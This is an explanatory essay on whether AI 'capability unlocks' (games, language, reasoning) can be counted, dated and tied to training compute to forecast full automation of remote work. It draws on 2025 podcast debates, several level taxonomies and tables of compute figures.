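# Capability unlocks in machine learning: can AI's major advances be counted, dated and used to forecast?

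## What is a capability unlock, and why do forecasters count them?

A capability unlock occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from doing a broad kind of task badly to doing it well. Forecasters count each unlock as a single event. Some count three since deep learning took off in 2012: complex games such as Go, then fluent language, then reasoning in mathematics and code. They estimate the rate at about one unlock every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in the computation used to train a model. Anyone who accepts this rate and can say how many more unlocks AI needs before it can do all the work people do at a computer can divide that number by the rate to forecast when that will happen.

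The argument in this form dates from two podcast conversations in spring 2025. It relies on a few machine learning terms.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

Deep learning is a way of making software learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The software is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different unit that measures a chip's speed.

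The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI systems, estimates that training AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of AI, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³, nearly six orders of magnitude more. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is roughly a billion times AlexNet's figure, or nine orders of magnitude more.

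Developers use this computation in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers adapt the base model. They may train it further on examples they have chosen, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward can depend on whether the answer is right. Developers used this kind of training to build the "reasoning systems" that appeared from late 2024, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Those steps require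 extra computation every time someone uses the system, and training compute does not include it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's.

### Where the count comes from

On 28 March 2025, Epoch AI released a podcast episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away*, in which two of its researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, tried to find out why they disagreed about the future of AI. Barnett expected large economic effects about as early as anyone at the organisation, while Erdil expected them later than anyone there. Some time into the conversation, Barnett offered a count of capability unlocks as an interpretation of a claim he kept hearing, that people could now see a clear path to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do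 everything a person can).

Barnett took these people to have in mind a list of general categories of ability. Game playing "fell" in the late 2010s, natural language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning were falling as he spoke. On this view, AI will be able to do everything once every category has fallen. If only three or four are left, that would take another 10 to 15 years at the past pace. Barnett thought the argument had some merit, though he called it "very vague".

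Erdil found Barnett's argument too optimistic. He said training compute had grown very fast over the decade in question and developers could not sustain that pace as 2030 approached. Barnett had meant to keep compute out of his argument, but he took up the point and suggested that perhaps only two or three domains were left, starting with agency (pursuing a goal through a long series of actions), then multimodality (handling text, images and sound together) or robotics. He asked how Erdil could be confident that AI would not master these during the scale-up already under way. Erdil doubted that the scale-up would be all that massive, so Barnett asked how much scaling the first three domains had taken. "Nine orders of magnitude," Erdil answered. Barnett agreed that nine more would be quite a lot and narrowed his argument to agency, which he thought might be very valuable even if AI mastered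 none of the other remaining domains.

Erdil thought that AI would probably gain one more capability on a par with mathematics before the end of the decade, and guessed that it would not be agency. Later in the episode, he reasoned that AI had gained three or four capabilities over nine orders of magnitude, and that a little more than three orders were still to come by 2030, so "maybe that gives us one more thing."

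Three weeks later, Erdil appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Tamay Besiroglu. The two had just left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In that episode, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu gave the fullest statement of the count. He told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and that several capabilities had been "unlocked" on the way. Between 2015 and 2020, AI systems learned to play specific complex games, including Go, chess and Dota. Large language models then brought sophisticated language, followed by abstract reasoning and coding, and maybe mathematics. He estimated roughly one unlock per three years, or per thousandfold increase in training compute.

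Besiroglu suggested that the capabilities still missing were coherence over very long stretches of work, agency and autonomy, and multimodal understanding as full as a person's. Based on analyses of energy and chip production, he thought perhaps three or four orders of magnitude of compute scaling were left. Beyond that point, data centres, power supply and chip factories would take up a sizeable part of what the world produces. He qualified both this estimate and the rate per order of magnitude with "maybe".

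### The argument as a list of premises

None of the three speakers set the argument out formally. Written as premises, it runs as follows.

1. There is a definite target, such as an AI system that can do any work a person can do remotely.
2. Reaching the target takes a limited number of broad competences, which AI systems gain one at a time.
3. Three of these competences have arrived since the early 2010s: games, language, and reasoning in mathematics and code.
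4. The rate at which they arrived will hold in future. It is either about one per three years or about one per three orders of magnitude of training compute.
5. It is possible to estimate how many competences are still missing. Barnett's guesses ran from two to four, and Erdil suspected more.
6. Training compute can grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before its cost becomes a serious share of the world economy.

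Barnett's version uses only the first five premises and a rate per year. Three unlocks in ten years is one every 3.3 years, so three or four more would take 10 to 13 years, close to the range he gave. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the rate per order of magnitude and add the sixth premise. Three unlocks in nine orders of magnitude is one every three, so the three or four orders still available would bring one more unlock and perhaps the start of another. If three competences are missing, developers need nine more orders but can count on four at most. After that, progress has to wait for slower growth in the supply of chips and power. Besiroglu wondered whether the economy could sustain the scaling, and Erdil estimated that literally all remote work would be automated around 2045.

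The shorter and longer forecasts thus used the same list of past events. The choice of unit explains little of the gap between them. The two rates in the fourth premise match exactly only if compute grows tenfold a year, and it has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that pace, three orders of magnitude take a little over four years and nine take about 13, which is still within Barnett's range. Counting in years and counting in FLOP therefore give much the same answer unless compute growth slows. The longer forecast depends on the sixth premise, together with a higher guess in the fifth.

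Compute could set the pace of unlocks even though people had to invent the methods behind them. Erdil told Barnett that researchers with more compute can run more experiments, and so find something new to try. They then scale up the resources behind the new method, as they did with reasoning models. He expected agency to come this way, rather than from simply training the next few versions of OpenAI's GPT models. He called this "a very abstract and vague roadmap", although he believed it would work. On this account, training compute is a proxy for many other things that grow along with it.

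### How many are left

Erdil suggested that his disagreement with Barnett was mostly about how many big discoveries remained. He assumed more by default, because AI had so far had little effect on the economy and people do many different kinds of work. He found it hard to believe that only one or two missing abilities kept AI from doing almost all of it.

He also distrusted claims that only one or two things are left, because someone could have said the same in 2010. His example was AI researcher Yann LeCun's common-sense questions about what happens when one object sits on top of another and somebody moves it. Models kept improving at such questions, but no economic transformation followed. Other weaknesses that people had mostly ignored while models were bad at everything became the obstacle instead. Barnett recalled that researchers used to call certain problems "AI-complete", meaning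 that solving one would solve them all, and the two agreed that the idea no longer seemed helpful.

Barnett answered that AI's small economic effect so far may not mean that many competences are missing, because they might be worth little until one system has all of them. He pointed out that most jobs require a worker to remember what has happened and why. Models in early 2025 lost track of the broad outline of a conversation after a few hours. He thought fixing that one defect would unlock a very large amount of value even if models got no better at images or sound.

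Patel suggested an even lower number. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling", removing a restriction that keeps an already capable model from being useful. Patel estimated that turning a base model into ChatGPT took about 1% more compute, spent on post-training, and that reasoning had also taken only a small share of the total. Long-term agency might take equally little. In that case, language models would already contain the main piece needed, and the rest could be added on top.

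Besiroglu replied that five years earlier one could have said the same about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Someone might have called it a little AGI that only needed some text to read, but giving it text would not have worked. Erdil added that people tried applying the approach to mathematics, with poor results. Besiroglu said reasoning looks simple only to people who already have everything it depends on. A team that set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to train on tens of thousands of graphics chips, assemble tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), and make the model fast enough for long chains of steps to be practical. He expected that some years later agency, too, would look simple in hindsight.

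### Why not extend a trend line instead?

Technology forecasters usually find a trend and extend it. When Patel asked why automation should take so long after such fast progress, Erdil replied that no trend gives a useful forecast of full automation. AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, and extending that trend puts full automation centuries away, which he did not believe either. He therefore asked how many core competences an AI would need for full automation, and how many the field had gained in the past 10 or 15 years.

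Erdil also made a forecast without counting unlocks. Nine days after the podcast, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued for a median of about 20 years. He estimated when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year, his rough figure for the world's wages for work that people can do remotely. That would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially at the same rate, but he expected growth to slow and so arrived at a later date.

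An older family of forecasts starts from the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a brain to estimate in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. She also converted better algorithms into the operations they save, giving a measure called effective compute, and her median date was 2050. This approach doesn't require a list of abilities, but forecasters who use it still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue hosted by Habryka in November 2023, three people who gave compute-based models serious weight had medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of nearly all remote jobs.

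Unlike the other methods, counting unlocks gives forecasters a reason to expect abilities that nobody can yet name. Erdil and Barnett used the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's term "zeroth-order" for forecasts in which the forecaster assumes that the future will be like the present with small improvements. Someone forecasting this way in 2015 would have expected better image labelling and better predictions of who would claim on their insurance, but would have missed language models completely. Erdil saw the same mistake in a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only about half a percent to output over ten years. If major new abilities have kept arriving, then leaving them out of a forecast for the coming decade is also an assumption, and Erdil thought it was a poor one.

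### Insights, records and emergent abilities

Other things in AI also come in countable units, and it is easy to confuse them with unlocks.

A technical insight is an advance in method, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design on which nearly all language models are based. The Median Group, a research group, built a forecasting model based on insights. Its forecast depends on a guess at what share of all such insights researchers have already found, much as Barnett's depends on N. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* gives the group's definition of insights as advances in understanding that improve what AI can do "without increase in resources expended". This definition deliberately excludes gains from using more computation. An unlock is a change in what systems can do, whether it came from an idea, a larger budget or, as with reasoning models, a good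 deal of both. Many insights may contribute to one unlock, and some insights lead to no unlock.

An unlock has to be broader than a record on one benchmark, where scores can rise very quickly. Barnett's example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Within about a year, models went from doing little better than guessing to beating the graduate students who had provided the human baseline. Erdil observed that in early 2025 the models that did best in programming competitions were not the best at ordinary software engineering. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evaluation gap": test results do not reliably show how a system will perform in real use, partly because some models' training data included the test questions.

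Erdil and Patel also discussed how broad a capability must be to count. Patel suggested that AI had already shown long-term agency by winning at StarCraft, a strategy game that requires sustained planning. Erdil disagreed because the system had learned only one very narrow environment. His standard was a model that could pick up an arbitrary new game released that year and play it, as most people can.

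In research on scaling, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, according to the definition that became standard in 2022. Researchers compare models of different sizes, often built to the same design and tested on one narrow task such as adding three-digit numbers. To identify an unlock, forecasters compare the best systems of one period with those of another across a whole class of tasks. The change need not be sudden, so a competence that took five years of steady improvement would still count as an unlock. People do conflate the two concepts. Erdil, for example, told Barnett that the next big thing after reasoning would probably be one that "suddenly emerges" with scaling and better algorithms.

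## Why do different catalogs give different counts?

Tamay Besiroglu counted three unlocks between 2012 and early 2025. Six weeks earlier, his co-founder had published a different list in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). That essay reproduced a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, and listed five abilities missing from the table that seemed important by 2025: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

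The two lists describe much the same progress. Erdil's five entries become three if question answering and reading comprehension are grouped as language, and programming and mathematics as reasoning. These three still differ from Besiroglu's, because Erdil includes image generation and leaves out games.

Anyone who makes such a list must decide how broad a capability must be to count as one entry, how well AI must perform before it has the capability, and when the record starts. Neither man stated his choices, and changing any of them can change the count.

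### Breadth, performance and starting date

Besiroglu's entry for games covers several programs, most of which could play only one game, while his entry for language covers a single kind of model that can do thousands of different things. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) distinguish narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They class ChatGPT as general, and both the grammar checker Grammarly and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as narrow. A forecaster who counted only general systems would have to drop games, but one who also counted narrow systems would need a reason to leave out AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino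 acid sequence.

The count depends just as much on the level of performance required. Morris and colleagues use five levels. "Emerging" systems do as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics. All three of Besiroglu's unlocks had therefore happened by then if Emerging performance is enough, but mathematics had not if Competent performance is required.

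Counts also depend on which people AI has to beat. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, which might have lowered its rating. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, proposed comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These adults are easier to beat at specialised work than skilled workers are, so unlocks would come earlier.

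People can disagree about the bar even for the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg thought the announcement premature. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that Legg doubted whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns most economically valuable work.

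The starting date causes a more basic problem. Besiroglu started his compute count at AlexNet but left image recognition, the task AlexNet was built for, off his list. He counts three unlocks over nine orders of magnitude of compute, or one every three orders of magnitude. Including image recognition in the same period would make four, or one every 2.25. He could reply that AlexNet only marks the start of the period, and that the rate should count only the unlocks that came after it. That arithmetic is fair, but it treats image recognition as an unlock that happened at time zero, so anyone adding up the competences AI has already gained should include it.

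An earlier start would change the list again. Morris and colleagues give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the same rating as AlphaGo. A list that began in 1990 could therefore date game playing before deep learning. Erdil told Patel that many major AI milestones since 1950 involved some kind of complex reasoning, and he gave chess and Go as examples. If Go is a reasoning task, games and reasoning may not be separate entries.

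### Aschenbrenner's school years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who coined the term "unhobbling", divided recent progress by the apparent age of the models. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. That makes two steps, but his forecast treated the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as one jump. Over those four years, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Training runs grew 3,000 to 10,000 times larger, and better algorithms added one or two orders of magnitude. He expected a second jump of about the same size by the end of 2027.

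Aschenbrenner counted rises in the general level of ability, not new kinds of task. GPT-4 wrote better prose, code and mathematics than GPT-2, and he counted all of these improvements as one jump. His count leaves out games because it includes only language models.

He listed unhobbling gains separately and had six of them by 2024:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model
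- chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps before answering
- scaffolding, for example having one model make a plan and another criticise the result
- tools such as a web browser
- longer context, so that a model can take in more text at once
- other improvements in post-training.

Adding these to the two steps would give a count of eight. Aschenbrenner found them hard to put on the same scale as compute, but he thought their combined effect was roughly as large.

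Aschenbrenner also named several ways in which models were still hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly did not think before they answered, could not work on something independently for a week, and knew little about the particular user. A few months later, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, partly fixed the failure to think before answering. Besiroglu counted reasoning as one of the three big unlocks since AlexNet, whereas it was one of several fixes on Aschenbrenner's list.

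The comparison with schoolchildren is weak, and Aschenbrenner himself called it "difficult and flawed". Lawfare described the claim that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high schooler as his first "leap of faith". In his own examples, GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, at least in the best of ten attempts, yet it could barely count to five. No preschooler has that mix of abilities. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so age is a fairly good guide to what a child can do. A language model can be far ahead at one task and far behind at another, so the school level it seems to match depends on the task.

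### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI had defined five levels of AI for its own use. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. According to Quartz, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and an agent can act for a user over several days.

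ChatGPT reached level one. In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that o1 was taking the company to the beginning of level two, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). By OpenAI's count, AI had taken one step and started on a second. This count leaves out Go and image recognition because the lowest level is a chatbot.

Altman added that the move from level one to level two "took a while" but that level two would make level three possible relatively quickly. If one unlock makes the next one easier, a forecast that assumes a steady rate based on past gaps will put the next unlock too late.

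The scale also has no level marked AGI, which Goldman (2024) pointed out in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. A forecaster who set the target at agents would count fewer remaining steps than one who set it at organisations, two levels higher.

### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by their five performance levels and by whether the systems are narrow or general. In 2023 they had examples of narrow systems at all five levels, including AlphaFold at the highest, "Superhuman". They had examples of general systems only at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Counting the levels reached therefore gives five steps for narrow AI and one for general AI.

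Dividing progress into more levels would yield a higher count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that DeepMind had classed systems only as narrow or general. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) used only three levels of AGI, the first of which covered the best systems of the time.

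Each of these counts depends on where someone chose to set the thresholds, so none of them is a discovery about AI. If Morris and colleagues had set theirs at the 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, as they could have, the same systems would have reached a different number of levels.

### One history, three counts

The table below lists the same period three times to show how breadth affects the count. The coarse column has the three familiar unlocks, the middle column adds five others of broadly similar importance, and the fine column splits some of the entries.

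| Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| – | Image recognition | Naming objects in photographs; answering questions about pictures |
| Games | Games | Go; Dota; StarCraft |
| – | Translation | Translation |
| Language | Language | Question answering; reading comprehension; short essays |
| – | Image generation | Image generation |
| – | Protein structure prediction | Protein structure prediction |
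| Reasoning in mathematics and code | Reasoning in mathematics and code | Mathematics; short programs; software engineering |
| – | Computer use | Computer use |
| **3** | **8** | **15** |

There are reasons for these divisions. Chess is missing from the fine column because of Deep Blue. Short programs and software engineering are separate because GPT-4 could write short programs long before it could do much software engineering. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark taken from real software projects, and that adding scaffolding, in an agent called Devin, raised this to between 14% and 23%.

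Computer use is the most doubtful entry. In April 2025 Erdil said that AI could not even book a flight properly, though he expected it to manage by the end of the year. If tasks like that are enough, computer use belongs in a list that runs to 2026. Besiroglu wanted to see much more before changing his mind about how close AI was, including Erdil's test of an unfamiliar new game.

Over the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, the coarse list averages one unlock every 4.7 years, the middle list one every 21 months and the fine list one every 11 months. Over nine orders of magnitude of training compute, they average one unlock per 3, 1.1 and 0.6 orders of magnitude, respectively.

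A higher rate doesn't by itself bring the forecast closer. Suppose three coarse competences are still missing. The past three took 14 years, so at the same rate three more would take another 14. If a finer division turns each group of three into 15, the forecast is still 14 years. The forecast depends on the ratio of missing entries to past ones, which stays the same only if both groups are split by the same factor.

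There is little reason to think that forecasters divide past and missing unlocks equally finely. Past successes are easy to split because each came with named systems and benchmarks, while missing ones are often described by single words such as "agency". A forecaster who counts eight unlocks in the past and three in the future would predict that the remaining ones will take just over five years. Counting the past more coarsely than the future makes the forecast longer. Someone who counted three coarse unlocks in the past but used Aschenbrenner's five remaining hobbles as the list of missing ones would get 23 years.

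### What matters for general work

The best defence of the short list is that it was meant to include only the competences AI needs for a broad effect on the economy. This is a good reason to leave out protein structure prediction. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at its one task, but a system that can only predict the shapes of proteins cannot do anybody's whole job. Translation can reasonably count as part of language.

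But the same test excludes games, because very little remote work consists of playing Go or Dota. Counting games because the methods behind game-playing systems were useful later would mean counting insights, as the Median Group does, rather than abilities.

Image recognition, on the other hand, has a strong claim to be on the list. Office work is full of scans, charts and screens, and Besiroglu named full multimodal understanding as one of the things AI still lacked. A list based on relevance to work would therefore contain image recognition, language, and reasoning in mathematics and code. It still has three entries, but the first is AlexNet, so only two unlocks follow over the next nine orders of magnitude, or one every 4.5 orders. At that rate, the three or four orders that Besiroglu thought were left would not be enough for another unlock.

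It is also hard to know in advance which competences general work requires. Erdil pointed out that people think of a travel agent as someone who books flights and hotels, but booking takes up only a small part of the agent's time. He thought this kind of misunderstanding leads more optimistic forecasters to underestimate how many competences a job requires. If he is right, a short list of missing competences is more likely to be too short than too long.

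### Are mathematics and code one unlock or two?

Besiroglu grouped abstract reasoning and coding together and added "maybe math". The argument for counting them as one entry is that one advance improved both. According to Axios, o1 was most immediately valuable in mathematics, science and coding when it appeared. The same kind of reinforcement learning also works for both mathematics and code.

But coding and mathematics did not start at the same level. In Morris and colleagues' ratings a year before o1, language models were already Competent at simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics. Erdil listed the two separately. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and split coding among three of them. They put understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, and knowledge of coding under memory. Reasoning is a separate faculty.

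Sharing a method doesn't make two abilities one unlock, so they are better counted as two at a modest bar, such as writing simple programs. Counting them as one is defensible at a higher bar, where both needed reasoning models. Splitting them raises Besiroglu's count from three to four and changes his rate from one unlock every 3 orders of magnitude to one every 2.25. Adding image recognition instead has the same effect, and doing both gives five unlocks, or one every 1.8 orders of magnitude.

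### Rules that other people could apply

A forecaster could limit this freedom by writing down the rules for inclusion before looking at the history, then asking several people to apply them separately without knowing what forecast would result. The spread in their counts would show how much depends on judgement. Besiroglu did neither. Morris and colleagues wrote down performance thresholds, but they assigned the example systems to levels themselves and called the assignments approximate. They also did not specify which tasks a general system must master, or what share of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, adds that DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

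Burnell and colleagues come closer, with written definitions of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They want to test each faculty with private tasks, have a third party audit the tasks and results, and give people the same tasks under the same conditions. This would produce a profile of one system at one time. To make a dated catalog, somebody would also have to test old systems and record when AI first passed the median person on each faculty, which could give up to ten unlocks. Nobody can do this properly with today's benchmarks, which Burnell and colleagues say have large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking).

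## When did game play, language and reasoning arrive, and at what training compute?

Besiroglu dated only one of his three unlocks, game play, which he placed between 2015 and 2020, and he gave no compute level for any of them. His rate is an average over the whole period. Testing it requires choosing an event to mark each unlock, such as the first system that did the task at all, the first that matched experts, or the first that many people used. For language, the choice changes the date by about four years and the training compute by four orders of magnitude.

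Compute figures come from Epoch AI's database unless another source is cited. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, its staff take training compute from the developers' publications where they can. Otherwise they estimate it from the network's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips and the training time. They label each record as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in either direction. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, describes these as 90% ranges. A factor of 30 is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is half the gap Besiroglu puts between one unlock and the next.

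### Games

In December 2013 DeepMind presented DQN, a network that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Training it took 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 170 times less than AlexNet had needed a year earlier. If game play is dated by its first demonstration, it arrived below the compute level at which Besiroglu starts counting. In February 2015 a later version played 49 Atari games about as well overall as a professional games tester.

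AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the version that played Fan and 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for the version that played Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, followed in October 2017. MIRI (2017), a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, noted that it was superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Expert play in more complicated video games came in 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, by October. The date for expert-level game play is between 2016 and 2019, depending on the game.

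Go players study with programs such as KataGo, but game-playing AI did not become a product for hundreds of millions of people the way chatbots did.

KataGo (2019) also shows how quickly the compute needed for a milestone can fall. Its training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 28 times less than AlphaGo Zero's. OpenAI retrained its Dota system from scratch with a fifth of the original compute. The compute figure for a milestone is therefore the amount that the first team to reach it happened to use, with that year's methods.

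### Language

GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs in February 2019. Its training took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same amount as the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It was trained with about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2 and could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

Wide use of language models has an unusually clear start date, November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

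Expert performance is much harder to date. It is usually dated to GPT-4, but half a year after that model's release, Morris and colleagues still rated the leading language models one level below Expert at short essays. If they were right, huge numbers of people were using language models before the models wrote like experts. Game-playing AI, by contrast, beat the experts but never came into wide use.

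### Reasoning in mathematics and code

Minerva is a reasonable choice for the first demonstration in mathematics. Google made it by further training an existing language model, PaLM, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Minerva solved about half the problems in a benchmark of competition mathematics. Its total training compute was 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3.5's.

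Working code came earlier and took less compute. OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs in July 2021 after training on 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which did roughly as well as the median entrant in programming contests in February 2022, used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, also less than GPT-3. Dating the third unlock by its first working code would therefore put it at slightly less training compute than the second.

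OpenAI released the first reasoning model proper, a preview of o1, to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anybody could use for free. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Expert level could date from then, although Olympiad contestants are school students. In 2026 AI systems met a much higher standard by solving famous problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for R1 but none for o1, o3 or GPT-5, because OpenAI does not publish its training compute.

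The table lists the milestones in order of date. The last column gives the number of orders of magnitude above AlexNet.

| Milestone | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Above AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0 |
| DQN plays Atari games | Dec 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | −2.2 |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | Oct 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Mar 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.6 |
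| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.6 |
| OpenAI Five beats Dota 2 champions | Apr 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 5.2 |
| AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 |
| Minerva | Jun 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Nov 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | unknown | – |
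| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 |
| Mathematical Olympiad golds | Jul 2025 | unknown | – |
| Proofs of famous open problems | 2026 | unknown | – |

The unlocks overlap. GPT-2 came out before AI had beaten the best human teams at Dota 2, and Minerva before ChatGPT.

### Did AlphaGo Zero use as much compute as GPT-3?

For several years, the accepted view was that game play and language arrived at nearly the same training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, which would be about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On these figures, the rule of one unlock per three orders of magnitude fails at its second step, from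 games to language.

Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 480 times less than GPT-3. That gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude is close to what Besiroglu's rule requires. No entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains the lower figure, but simple arithmetic almost certainly does.

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had about 47 million connection weights in its main layers and applied each one at all 361 points of the board. Each application took one multiplication and one addition, so evaluating a position took 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Learning from a position took about three times as many, because the training algorithm also worked backwards through the network to adjust it. DeepMind trained this version on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions. That training therefore took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's current figure.

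That leaves out the games the positions came from. The program played 29 million games against itself and evaluated about 1,600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 9 × 10¹² evaluations, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Playing therefore took about 500 times as much computation as learning, and the total is almost the same as GPT-3's. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, similarly used 5,000 chips to play games and only 64 to train the network.

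Whether to count self-play in AlphaGo Zero's training compute depends on what the total is for. A forecast of what developers can afford should include it, because DeepMind had to pay for it and AlphaGo Zero would have had nothing to learn from without it. But GPT-3's compute doesn't include the effort people put into writing its training text, so a comparison of how much learning each ability took would leave out both self-play and that writing. The same rule has to apply to reasoning models, which generate their own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning.

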